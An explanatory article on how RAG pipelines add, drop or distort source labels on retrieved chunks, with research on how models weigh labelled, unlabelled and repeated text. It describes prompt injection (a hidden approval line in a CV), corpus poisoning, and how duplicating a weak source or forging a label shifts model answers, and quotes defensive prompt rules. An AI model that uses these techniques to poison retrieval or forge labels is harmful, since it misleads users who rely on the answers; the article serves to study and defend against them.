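# Source labels on retrieved text: how they change what language models believe, and how they are forged

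## Retrieval-augmented generation and what a source label is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), when a user asks a question, a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and pastes them into the prompt, the text that a large language model continues. The model then writes the answer. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, which ends at some date and leaves out things like a company's internal files. Customer support assistants often use RAG, as do chatbots that search the web.

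A source label is text or a field beside a retrieved passage that gives the passage's title, publisher or web address. Not every passage has one. People weigh a claim partly by who makes it, but models don't necessarily use labels this way. A model can give the same answer with or without an accurate label, and a false label can determine its answer.

### From question to answer

*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides a RAG system into indexing, retrieval, generation and an orchestration layer that decides which of the others to run. Indexing usually happens long before any query. The software splits each document into chunks and computes a representation of each one, which may be a set of word statistics (BM25 is the standard formula for scoring these) or an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together.

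Chunks are short. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a test set from Google results. They slid a window of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) along each web page in steps of 256, and kept the stretches whose embeddings best matched the query's. A sentence taken from the middle of a policy page loses the heading, logo and address bar that would show a human reader whose page it was. To keep that information available, the software has to store it separately as metadata.

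When a question arrives, the system may first rewrite it into better search terms. It then scores the chunks and keeps the best few. Wang and colleagues describe a common two-stage version, in which BM25 fetches a hundred or more candidates and embeddings narrow them down. A reranking step can then reorder the remaining chunks and drop weak matches. All of these scores measure how well a chunk fits the question, not whether it is right. Wang and colleagues point out that most RAG methods treat the collection as reliable. They give PubMed, the medical literature database, as a counterexample because it contains fraudulent publications.

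The next component, the augmenter, is the code that formats the retrieved chunks and inserts them into a prompt template, which is fixed wording with slots. A source label kept until this step can be lost here. For example, the pipeline in *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a paper about chunking rather than labels, stores the source document and position of every chunk. But its template has one slot for the five retrieved chunks, one for the question, and none for the source, so GPT-5, which wrote the answers, apparently saw the chunks without source labels. Software frameworks differ in how their default templates handle labels.

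The model receives the finished prompt as a single stream of tokens. In chat models, role tags mark which party (system, user, assistant or tool) each stretch of text belongs to. The application sets these tags, and each model family writes them with its own special tokens, which *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records model by model. Role tags identify sources only coarsely, since a tool message holding ten search results has one tag for all ten.

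### One refund question, four prompts

Larkfield Audio is an invented shop whose support assistant searches the shop's help pages and some of the public web. A customer asks how long they have to return headphones for a refund. The search finds one chunk from Larkfield's current refund policy, which gives 30 days, and another from a public forum, where anyone can register and post, which gives 60. The correct answer is 30. The wording of the two chunks is identical except for the number, so style doesn't indicate which is correct.

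With no labels, the augmenter produces this:

```
Answer the question using the context below.

Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.

Question: How long do I have to return headphones for a refund?
```

Both are unlabelled chunks, and the blank line between them is the only delimiter, meaning a string that marks where a chunk or label begins and ends. The other three prompts keep the same instruction and question and change only the middle. With index labels:

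```
Passage 1: Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

Passage 2: Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.
```

With source labels:

```
Source: Larkfield Audio, refund policy
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

Source: HeadphoneTalk public forum, post by a member
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.
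```

And with source and trust labels:

```
Source: Larkfield Audio, refund policy
Status: checked by Larkfield staff
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

Source: HeadphoneTalk public forum, post by a member
Status: unchecked
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.
```

The first prompt gives no good reason to prefer either number, so the best available answer is probably to report both. The same is true of the second prompt. An index label lets the answer cite passage 2, which looks like sourcing to the customer, but the label contains no information about where passage 2 came from. Real systems often combine the two kinds of label. Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, numbers the articles it retrieves and instructs the model to turn each number into a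 link to the article's address. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt.

Unlike a source label, a trust label records somebody's judgement about trustworthiness, which can take a lot of work to make. Before the Icelandic service relaunched, five experts spent about eight weeks producing 551 evaluations of its answers. They flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Their comments also suggest that a single judgement per document is not enough. One reviewer flagged an article in an answer that used it for facts, but later found the same article very suitable in an answer about the public debate.

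The two refund chunks form a knowledge conflict, a case in which two chunks, or a chunk and the model's training, give different answers. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the usual names: an inter-context conflict is between pieces of text in the prompt, as here, and a context-memory conflict is between the prompt and what the model learned in training. (There is also an intra-memory conflict, where the model's own answer changes with the phrasing of the question.)

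The right answer depends on why the chunks disagree. Cattan and colleagues distinguish five situations, one of which is no conflict. If the forum post repeats a rule that Larkfield dropped last year, it is outdated, and the answer should follow the newer source. If the poster invented the 60 days, the post is misinformation, and the answer should ignore it. If 60 days is the real limit for members of a loyalty scheme, the chunks are complementary, and the answer should give both. The fifth category, conflicting opinions, hardly applies to a refund period. The wording of the two chunks is the same in all three cases. A date on the forum post would help identify outdated information, and a publisher's name would help identify misinformation, which is much of the reason for having labels.

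Experts found some disagreement in 297 of Cattan and colleagues' 458 queries, but the researchers had picked queries likely to produce it, so the proportion is a poor guide to everyday searches. Only five queries involved misinformation. Models still have difficulty telling the causes of disagreement apart. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reran the test on 406 of the queries, and the best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the right category for 70% of them.

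Labels also help in counting independent sources. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that several retrieved copies may all derive from one article. Without labels, five forum threads quoting the same 60-day post look like five independent sources.

### No label, some labels, and "source unknown"

The four prompts treat both chunks alike, which real prompts often fail to do. It helps to keep three cases apart.

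In the first case, no chunk has a label because the template dropped every source name, including those of the policy page and the forum. A missing label therefore gives no information about any particular chunk.

In the second, some chunks have labels and others don't. The policy chunk might be labeled "Larkfield Audio, refund policy" while the forum chunk has no label. This can happen without anyone intending it. In a test by Khatri and colleagues, every search result came with its address and title, but with a publication date only where one was available, so some labels were less complete than others. The forum chunk might lack a label because its origin is unknown or because the software lost a field.

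The third case is a chunk labeled "source unknown". This label is itself a claim that somebody looked for an origin, or at least had a place to record one, and has none to report.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed each of 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person or thing that disagreed on one detail, such as a birth date. In some prompts neither table had a source. In others both did, or one had a source and the other was marked "No source available". As a check, they repeated this last condition without the "No source available" label. They warn that the model then cannot tell information that has no source from information whose source the prompt doesn't show, and they consider this version a less reliable measure of whether models prefer attributed text. The measured preferences differed between the two versions, so a result about chunks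 marked "No source available" shouldn't be applied to a system that strips all labels or one that occasionally loses them.

### Who can write which part of the prompt

Three parties matter here: the operator who runs the system, the authors of the documents, and an outside attacker with no access to the operator's computers. The last two can be the same person. A forum member who posts a false refund rule on purpose is a document author with bad intentions. In the refund example the parts divide up like this:

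| Part of the prompt | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Instruction, template wording, delimiters | Larkfield, or the makers of the framework it uses |
| Role tags | The application software |
| Question | The customer |
| Text of the policy chunk | Larkfield's staff |
| Text of the forum chunk | Any forum member, including an attacker |
| Source label on the forum chunk | Larkfield's augmenter, often with words copied from the forum page |
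| Trust label | Larkfield's staff or software |

The row for the source label is less clear-cut because Larkfield's code adds a line beginning "Source:", but the text after the colon may be the thread's title, which a forum member typed. A web address is safer if Larkfield's software recorded it when fetching the page, because the poster has much less control over it.

The model also doesn't receive the table's divisions. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the output as if a firm boundary had separated the two. The model has no such boundary and only predicts the next token. This allows prompt injection, in which text supplied as data takes effect as an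 instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it.

The forum post is a less obvious problem because it contains no instructions, only a wrong number. Role tags mostly address unwanted instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks instructions by the role of the message they appear in and gives tool output and quoted text no authority by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the same ranking as a way to decide which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would ignore any instructions in the forum post but could still believe its figure of 60 days.

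Corpus poisoning means planting documents in a searched collection so that the system retrieves them and changes its answer. The attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the search covers. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page in 2026 and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day. They also cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network of sites in a third of the responses tested. Later researchers attributed such cases less to wholesale poisoning than to data voids, which are questions on which little authoritative text exists. For Larkfield, the risk would then be greatest on points its policy page never covers, such as headphones received as a gift.

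An operator can stop outsiders from adding text to the search results by searching only documents it controls. Evrópuvefur's curated collection holds about 670 articles that its editors approved between 2011 and 2013. The experts flagged those sources far less often than web pages, and only for being out of date. They had a different list of possible reasons for each kind of source, so the comparison is loose. The archive had nothing on the events of 2026, and the model said it could not answer many questions about them.

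## How prompt templates add, drop or change source labels

A system can store the publisher and address of every chunk without sending either to the model. Whether the model receives them depends on a few lines of formatting code, which a developer who accepts a framework's defaults may never look at.

### The formatting step

LangChain's *create_stuff_documents_chain* is a function from a popular framework for building applications on language models. It "stuffs" all the retrieved chunks into one prompt, in four steps:

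1. For each chunk, the code takes the text and the metadata. LangChain puts the text in a variable named `page_content` and each metadata field in a variable with the field's own name.
2. It uses those variables to fill a per-document template, the document prompt.
3. It joins the filled templates into one string, with a separator between them.
4. It inserts that string into the main prompt, at a slot named `context`.

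A source label stored as metadata has to be added to the text at step 2. If the document prompt has no slot for the publisher, the publisher's name is dropped. After step 3 joins the chunks, only the separator marks where one ends and the next begins. The usual separator is a blank line, which is also common within documents, so one chunk with two paragraphs looks the same as two chunks with one paragraph each.

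### Two defaults

Suppose Larkfield's software stores two metadata fields with each chunk: `source` and `crawl_id`, which is a number its web crawler uses for bookkeeping. LangChain's default document prompt contains only the text, so neither field reaches the model. The model receives the two refund sentences separated by a blank line, as in the first of the four refund prompts. To include the source, the developer has to supply a document prompt with a line for `source` above the text.

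LlamaIndex, another framework, has the opposite default. As LlamaIndex's *Defining and Customizing Documents* explains, the software writes each metadata field on its own line as a key and a value, leaves a blank line, and then adds the text. The same two chunks become:

```
source: Larkfield Audio, refund policy
crawl_id: 20817

Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

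source: HeadphoneTalk public forum, post by a member
crawl_id: 20944

Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.
```

The prompt includes the labels, along with a crawl number that is no use to the model. Here, a blank line separates each label from its text and each chunk from the next, so the model has to infer from the wording which label goes with which passage. That is probably easy with two short chunks and harder with ten long ones.

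Developers can exclude fields, and LlamaIndex keeps separate exclusion lists for the model and for the embeddings used in search. Its example hides the file name from the model but leaves it in the embedding, where it may improve retrieval. Larkfield's policy page could then rank first partly because its file name contains "refund-policy", even though the model never receives that name. Calling `get_content` in its LLM mode returns the exact string the model gets for one chunk.

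LangChain and LlamaIndex also differ when some chunks lack a metadata field. A document prompt in LangChain can use only metadata keys that all the documents have. If some forum posts have no `source`, the developer must leave the label off every chunk or fill the gaps with a placeholder. LlamaIndex builds each chunk's label from whatever metadata that chunk has, so the policy chunk can get a source label while the forum chunk gets none.

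### Newer retrieval agents

LangChain's more recent code is for agents, in which the model decides when to search. Its ready-made search tool, *create_retriever_tool*, also comes without a document prompt. In the version 0.3 source code, the tool uses a template that contains only the document's text unless the developer supplies another.

Tutorials, which developers presumably copy, differ in how they label sources. In a May 2026 tutorial, LangChain builds the same question-answering system in two ways. In the first, an agent's search tool writes "Source:" and the chunk's whole metadata before the text. The second, simpler version always searches once and then answers, and it joins the text of the chunks without any labels. A developer who switched from the first to the second to save a model call would also drop every source label, probably without meaning to.

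The October 2026 version of LangChain's *Build a custom RAG agent with LangGraph* searches three posts from one researcher's blog. It also joins the retrieved text without source labels, though the code has stored each post's address. This does little harm when all three posts have the same author. If the index held Larkfield's policy and a public forum, the same code would produce the unlabelled refund prompt. Before the system answers, a separate model call grades the retrieved text, but only for relevance to the question. It grades the joined string as a whole, so the 30-day and 60-day chunks would pass together.

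In a November 2026 tutorial for Deep Agents, a newer toolkit, LangChain labels every chunk. The search tool saves each chunk to its own file under a line that begins "# Source:" and gives the address. If the metadata has no address, the code writes "unknown". This only means that the field was empty, perhaps because an earlier step lost the address, but the model can't tell whether someone searched for the origin and found none. LangChain also warns that the header doesn't reliably protect against instructions hidden in a document.

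### Fields for the model and fields for the interface

Source information can reach the user without reaching the model. In the May tutorial from LangChain, the search tool returns a string for the model and a separate "artifact" for the application, containing the original documents and their metadata. Larkfield could use the artifact to show links to the policy page and the forum thread under each answer, while sending the model unlabelled text. A customer who saw both links might reasonably think the assistant had compared the sources.

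Some model providers do part of the formatting themselves. In Anthropic's *Citations* format, the developer sends each document as a block with several fields, and Anthropic prepares the blocks for its Claude models. Claude receives the optional `title` and `context` fields with the text but can't cite them. Anthropic suggests putting metadata in `context` because titles have a length limit. Larkfield might write "Published by Larkfield Audio, checked by staff" in that field. If Claude then called 30 days the official limit, it could cite the sentence containing the number but not the label indicating that the limit was official.

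The sample code from Anthropic sets `context` to "This is a trustworthy document." That is a trust label, and Claude receives it whether or not anybody has checked the document. (The sample question asks what color the grass and sky are, so the example gives no idea how much the label matters.)

Anthropic's *Search results* describes a second type of block, meant for RAG. Its `source` and `title` fields are required, and each citation returns both to the application. Anthropic says that a document's title and context go to the model, but doesn't say this about these two fields. Its advice to write descriptive titles suggests that Claude does receive them, and a developer could check by asking a question that only the title answers. The source may be a web address or an internal code. A code such as `kb://article-1234` would give the model little information about who wrote the text.

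Search-result blocks have no `context` field, but a developer can add a note to a search result in its title or among its text blocks. Anthropic makes a note among the text blocks citable like the rest of the text. A line there reading "unchecked forum post" would look like part of the post.

### Other places where labels disappear

A template can use only the metadata that earlier steps kept. The first losses can come when software converts a Word file or PDF to plain text. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, measured the loss of color and highlighting, which can disappear in the same way as source labels. They collected policy documents in which some requirements were marked in red or highlighted, and asked a model to list the marked ones. With a parser that kept the markings, the model scored 0.690 on F1, a measure that combines how many marked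 requirements it found with how many of its picks were right. With text from Docling, a document converter, it scored 0.150, and with plain text 0.075. Neither conversion produced an error message. With Docling's text, the model wrongly picked unmarked requirements about four times as often.

The task asks for exactly the information that the converter deletes, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary questions. A mistake in the researchers' own parser is more informative about source labels. Zhao and colleagues didn't notice until they ran an outside benchmark that the parser had been skipping headers, footers, footnotes and document properties. Companies tend to put their name, a version date or the word "draft" in those places.

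Chunking also separates text from its source label. LangChain's May tutorial uses a blog post that opens with a line giving its date and author. The splitter cuts the post into 66 chunks, and only the first contains that line. The other 65 have only the post's web address in their metadata. This address happens to include the author's name and the date, but a forum thread's address might include neither. One remedy is to copy the label into the text of each chunk. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, split Wikipedia pages into chunks of 100 tokens and put the page's title at the start of each, so the title reaches the model even if the template has no slot for it.

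Systems that read chunks in stages can lose labels between stages. LlamaIndex's *Completion Prompts Customization* shows a default "refine" prompt, which gives the model an existing answer and new context, and instructs it to improve the answer if the context helps. The version for chat models forbids any direct reference to the earlier answer or the context. Suppose the model sees the policy chunk first and answers "30 days". At the next stage, the prompt contains "30 days" with no label, next to a forum chunk that still has one. The chat version also instructs the model to repeat the original answer when in doubt. This favors the answer from the first chunk, which is correct here but would be wrong if the forum chunk had come first.

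Summarizing can also drop source labels. In LangChain's Deep Agents tutorial, the main agent passes each chunk's file to a subagent, a separate model call that returns a summary of under 300 words. The instructions ask for the source address in the summary, so the label is kept only if the subagent copies it. The main agent then merges overlapping facts and removes duplicate addresses, so it may no longer be clear which address supported which fact.

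Developers may also leave labels out on purpose, to save tokens. LangChain's LangGraph tutorial splits its text into chunks of about 100 tokens, and adding the full blog address to each chunk would take perhaps 20 more, lengthening the retrieved text by around a fifth. A short publisher name would add much less, and with longer chunks the difference hardly matters.

### Instructions to rely on the context

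The main prompt usually tells the model how to use the chunks. The default in LlamaIndex asks for an answer based on "the context information and not prior knowledge", and LangChain's *DEFAULT_TEXT_QA_PROMPT_TMPL*, part of its older code, has the same wording. LlamaIndex gives an example using an index that holds a single essay by the programmer Paul Graham. When asked who Joe Biden is, GPT-4o mini replied that the provided information had no details about him. After the developer changed the template to allow the model's own knowledge, the model gave a short biography. This is one example rather than a test, but it shows that the wording can change an answer.

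The default makes sense for a shop's refund period, because the shop's own page is a better guide than what the model learned in training about refunds in general. But the instruction places all retrieved text above the model's own knowledge, whether it comes from the policy page or the forum post. If the forum post claimed that customers have 60 years to return headphones, the model's general knowledge would be a good reason to doubt it, and the prompt instructs the model to set that knowledge aside.

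The chat version of LlamaIndex's default prompt describes the model as a question-answering system that is "trusted around the world" and tells it never to refer directly to the context. An answer such as "Larkfield's policy page gives 30 days, though a forum post gives 60" arguably breaks that rule. So with LlamaIndex's defaults, the model receives the source labels but may leave them out of its answer to the customer.

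Recent LangChain prompts are more cautious and tell the model to treat the context as data, ignore any instructions inside it, and say when it doesn't know the answer. These instructions address hidden commands and missing information, but not chunks that disagree. A developer who adds source labels probably also needs to explain in the prompt how to use them, for instance that Larkfield's own pages take priority on questions about its policies.

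### Index labels and citations

For answers with citations, LlamaIndex uses another format. The code in LlamaIndex's *Build RAG with in-line citations* takes each chunk's text without its metadata, splits it again, and heads the pieces "Source 1:", "Source 2:" and so on. Despite the word "source", these are index labels. They also number pieces rather than publishers, so a long policy page could become Sources 1 to 3 and the forum post Source 4. (The new pieces are copies that appear to keep the stored metadata, so a later formatting step may put the real source back in front. Printing the final prompt would settle it.)

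The numbers let users check an answer against its source. In the sample output of LlamaIndex's *citation query engine*, an answer about an essayist's early life ends in "[1]", and the user can check it against the passage headed "Source 1:". If Larkfield's assistant answers "60 days [2]", a customer can likewise open passage 2 and find the sentence that supports it, even though the answer is wrong.

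Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model might answer from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then find a document containing the word "Berlin" to cite. That citation may be correct without being faithful, which they call post-rationalization. Even a faithful citation would not be enough for Larkfield, though, because a model could take the figure of 60 days from the forum post and cite the post without giving any weight to who wrote it.

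To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere trained for RAG, with Cohere's own template. The template has the model predict which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then write an answer without citations, and then write one with them. The researchers took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added each to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase doesn't support an answer, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model was matching words. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when it was a random document, 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

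The abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which the test can't establish. The document that originally supported the phrase was still in the prompt, so the model may have drawn its answer from there and cited the altered document as well. The experiment does show that a stray phrase in a document can lead a model to cite that document, at least for the one 2024 model tested.

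van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Their prompt told the model to cite a document only for information it took from that document. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with one that didn't. Then they copied internal activations from one run into the other, to find which parts of the model made it open a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

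Much of the decision to cite depended on whether a name such as "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Early layers marked the name as repeated, and later layers used that mark. The model's internal state at the answer itself ("Kampala") was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that the choice to cite is partly separate from producing the answer. Van Dort and Heuss also amplified the components that favored citing by a factor of 1.2, which restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were right.

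The method finds components without tracing how they connect, and most of the evidence comes from short questions about single facts. When a question needed several documents, the model cited exactly the right set 0.1% of the time, and 2.4% after the same amplification. Larger models that cite well may work differently.

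## Labelled against unlabelled text when two chunks disagree

A source label may not affect a model's answer even when it reaches the model. One way to test this is to give the model two chunks that disagree, then add or change only the labels. Schuster and colleagues did this with 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the trained weights. The models favored text with a named source over text marked "No source available", but putting the text they favored less into the prompt twice usually reversed the preference.

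### How the experiment measured preference

The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset. The models had learned nothing about them in training, so the only conflict was between the two pieces of text. The researchers changed one detail at a time, such as moving a date of birth by up to a year or a budget by up to 20%. This gave 7,440 conflicting pairs. Without any sources, the models picked the changed version between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither version was noticeably easier to believe.

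Each prompt showed the two versions as tables, to remove differences in writing style, and asked about the one detail on which they differed. The model had to answer A or B. A heading on each table named its source, which was also invented: a government office such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a social media account or a private person. Since the models had no history with any of these names, they could respond only to the kind of source. (They could tell the four kinds apart almost perfectly when asked.)

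Instead of reading a written answer, the researchers took the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens "A" and "B" and rescaled them to add up to one. Their measure of source preference is:

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

In the refund example, option A is 30 days. Suppose that without labels a model gives "A" a probability of 0.44 and "B" 0.36, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. Rescaled so that the two options sum to 1, P(A) is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. Suppose also that P(A) rises to 0.80 when the 30-day chunk is labelled "Larkfield Audio, refund policy" and the other chunk is labelled with the forum's name. SP is then 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 in favor of the policy page.

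The 30-day chunk had a slight lead before any labels appeared, perhaps only because it came first. Many of the 13 models strongly favoured one position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If reversing the order raised P(A) from 0.41 to 0.64, the SP would be 23 points, compared with an average of 24.

SP measures a shift in probability, so a model that moved from 0.20 to 0.40 would score 20 points and still answer 60 days. Over the whole dataset, though, the starting probability averages about 0.5, so an average SP of 30 points means the favored side ends up with a probability of roughly 0.8.

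### Named sources against "No source available"

All 13 models favored the table with a named source over the one without, whichever of the four kinds of source it was. When both tables had sources, the overall ranking was government first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, while the order of private persons and social media accounts varied. No model had circular preferences, and the overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or replaced A and B with 1 and 2.

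The gaps between kinds of source were sometimes small. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, a government source gained 29.6 points against "No source available" but only 3.4 against a social media account. For that model, having a named source mattered much more than which source was named. A label such as "HeadphoneTalk public forum, post by a member" might do little to make a model less likely to give the 60-day answer, and could even lead it to prefer that answer to the one on a policy page that had lost its own label.

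When both sources were of the same kind, all the models tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. To check whether any large number would have this effect, the researchers relabeled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Age, gender, academic titles and whether a newspaper was local had only weak effects.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them tables to compare. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behavior but was significantly stronger. In 38, it was the opposite of the model's behavior. So if Larkfield asked its model whether company policies are more reliable than forum posts, a sensible reply would be weak evidence of how the model handles the two in a prompt.

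Forcing a model to choose between A and B could create preferences it would not otherwise show. The researchers therefore added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is arguably the right response to two equally plausible tables with no sources. Eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest, 59.4%. Adding sources lowered that model's figure to 45.8% but raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 46.2% to 55.9%, so labels had no consistent effect on the probability of abstaining. Eleven of the models ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as they had in the forced choice.

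This makes it unlikely that the ranking comes only from the forced choice. But the test was still multiple-choice, so the models couldn't write an answer that reported both versions with their sources.

### When the label is missing altogether

A model could treat the words "No source available" as a warning. Schuster and colleagues also tested a version without the phrase and found weaker preferences than in any of their other setups. Almost all the models still favored text from governments and newspapers over text with no label, but naming a private person or social media account no longer reliably gave text an advantage. When the researchers ranked the four kinds of source by how well each did against text with no label, the order matched the main experiment for only four of the 13 models.

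Part of the original effect therefore probably came from the words "No source available". It is hard to say how much, because the researchers also removed the mention of sources from the instruction at the top of the prompt. Either change could have made the models give less weight to labels.

For Larkfield, a labelled policy page would probably keep an advantage over an unlabelled forum post. If instead the policy page loses its label and the forum post keeps a member's name, the outcome depends on the model.

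### Repeating the weaker source

The researchers then put a government source, the kind that models favored most, against social media accounts, and added support for the social media side in different ways. In the refund example, the plainest version would repeat one member's post:

```
Source: Larkfield Audio, refund policy
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

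Source: HeadphoneTalk public forum, post by member A
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.

Source: HeadphoneTalk public forum, post by member A
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.
```

In the experiment, adding a second copy of the social media version shifted preference toward it by an average of 30.04 points, even though the copy gave no new evidence. All 13 models then favored that version. The shift was only slightly larger, at 33.90 points, when the two copies carried the names of different accounts.

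In another version, two accounts shared the heading of a single table:

```
Source: Larkfield Audio, refund policy
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.

Sources: HeadphoneTalk public forum, posts by member A and member B
Customers may return headphones for a full refund within 60 days of delivery.
```

Here the shift was 6.17 points, and the models still favored the government source. The models responded far more to a second copy of the same post than to the name of a second person who agreed, although a second person's agreement is usually better evidence.

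Models also mostly favoured a claim that appeared in two copies marked "No source available" over a conflicting claim that appeared once with a named source. Repetition had an even larger effect when nothing in the prompt had a source, so labels seem to weaken it a little.

A retrieval system can produce such copies without an attacker. If it cuts pages into overlapping chunks, as Cattan and colleagues did, the same sentence can reach the prompt twice. The same can happen when forum members quote each other.

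Deleting exact duplicates would remove the problem in this experiment, since every repeated table was identical to the first. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) notes this limitation, and also that Schuster and colleagues tested repetition only where sources disagreed. Copies on the open web are often reworded, and a filter for identical text would miss the reworded ones.

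In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models unlabelled web passages on contested yes-or-no questions. All the passages opposed the answer the model gave on its own, and they either came from different documents or were paraphrases of a single document. Paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models tested (76.5% against 67.6% for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and 75.6% against 63.7% for a Gemini 2.5 model). When the answer did change, it took fewer passages from different documents than paraphrases (an average of 1.5 against 2.0 for DeepSeek-R1-8B), and the advantage of paraphrases appeared only as the copies accumulated.

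The effect weakened when the prompt already contained a passage on each side, which is closer to Larkfield's situation. Llama-3.1-70B then responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models sometimes still favored the paraphrases. So when a prompt contains both sides, paraphrases seem to sway models less dependably than the exact duplicates Schuster and colleagues used.

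Naphade also asked the models to reason step by step and found an average change in probability of less than half a point. This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because the models had already answered before the prompt asked them to reason, and changes in opposite directions can average out to near zero.

### Instructions and fine-tuning

An operator could tell the model to ignore repetition. Schuster and colleagues instructed models to identify the sources behind each option, assess their credibility and give no weight to simple repetition. The instruction strengthened the preference for the government source, and it helped more against one repeated account than against two different ones. In most cases it didn't restore the original ranking, though it did for the largest Llama model. A shorter instruction that mentioned credibility but not repetition worked slightly less well.

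The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out the assessment the instruction asked for. A model that could list its sources first might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers then trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and added a small set of trainable weights to a second copy, the "student". For each pair of prompts, where U has no repetition and R repeats one table, training minimized this loss:

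L = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary prompts. The second pushes the student's answer to a prompt with a repeated table toward the original model's answer without the repetition. A final round of training used the first term alone, to preserve more of the original preferences.

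Training used 1,500 prompts with newspapers and private persons as sources. For the test, the researchers used different entities, switched the sources to governments and social media accounts, and added the credibility instruction to the prompt. The figures below are in points of SP. The last column subtracts the shift from the preference, so a negative number means that repetition reversed the preference.

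| Government source against | Version of Gemma-3-4B | Preference without repetition | Shift from repetition | Preference left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No source available" | Original | 29.6 | 45.9 | −16.3 |
| "No source available" | Trained, with instruction | 21.5 | 9.55 | about 12 |
| Social media account | Original | 3.4 | 33.2 | −29.8 |
| Social media account | Trained, with instruction | 9.1 | 7.2 | about 2 |

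The researchers report a 79.2% reduction, from 45.9 to 9.55, as their best result. Combining the training with the instruction produced this reduction, but it also weakened the original preference for the government source by about a quarter. The government source remained only narrowly preferred to a social media account.

The method takes under an hour on one graphics card, but the researchers tried it on only one small model and one kind of question. A possible drawback is that, after training, the model treated two agreeing sources in separate tables more like two names on one table. That is right when one source copied the other, but if the two checked the fact independently, their agreement should count for more. The training gives the model no way to learn the difference.

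### Newer models

The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, the largest has 72 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial model. The closest test on newer models gives each source a track record instead of a recognizable kind of name. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 fictional cases, such as one in which two observers disagree about which cabinet a binder is in. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped only the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed. In separate prompts, they asked which observer had the better record.

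They also varied how many times a report appeared, and whether two reports traced back to one original record or to two. These are the results for some of the newer models, on the 300 most tightly controlled cases:

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of repeating a report | Effect of a second original record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points | −23.0 points | 42.3 points |
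| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | −2.7 points | 35.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 17.3 points | 27.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 2.7 points | 75.0 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | −7.0 points | 20.0 points |

All five models could identify which observer had the better record, but only some used that to decide between them. GPT-6 Sol changed which observer it sided with every time the records were swapped, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed. A model could therefore explain correctly why Larkfield's policy page is more reliable than a forum and still answer without using that difference.

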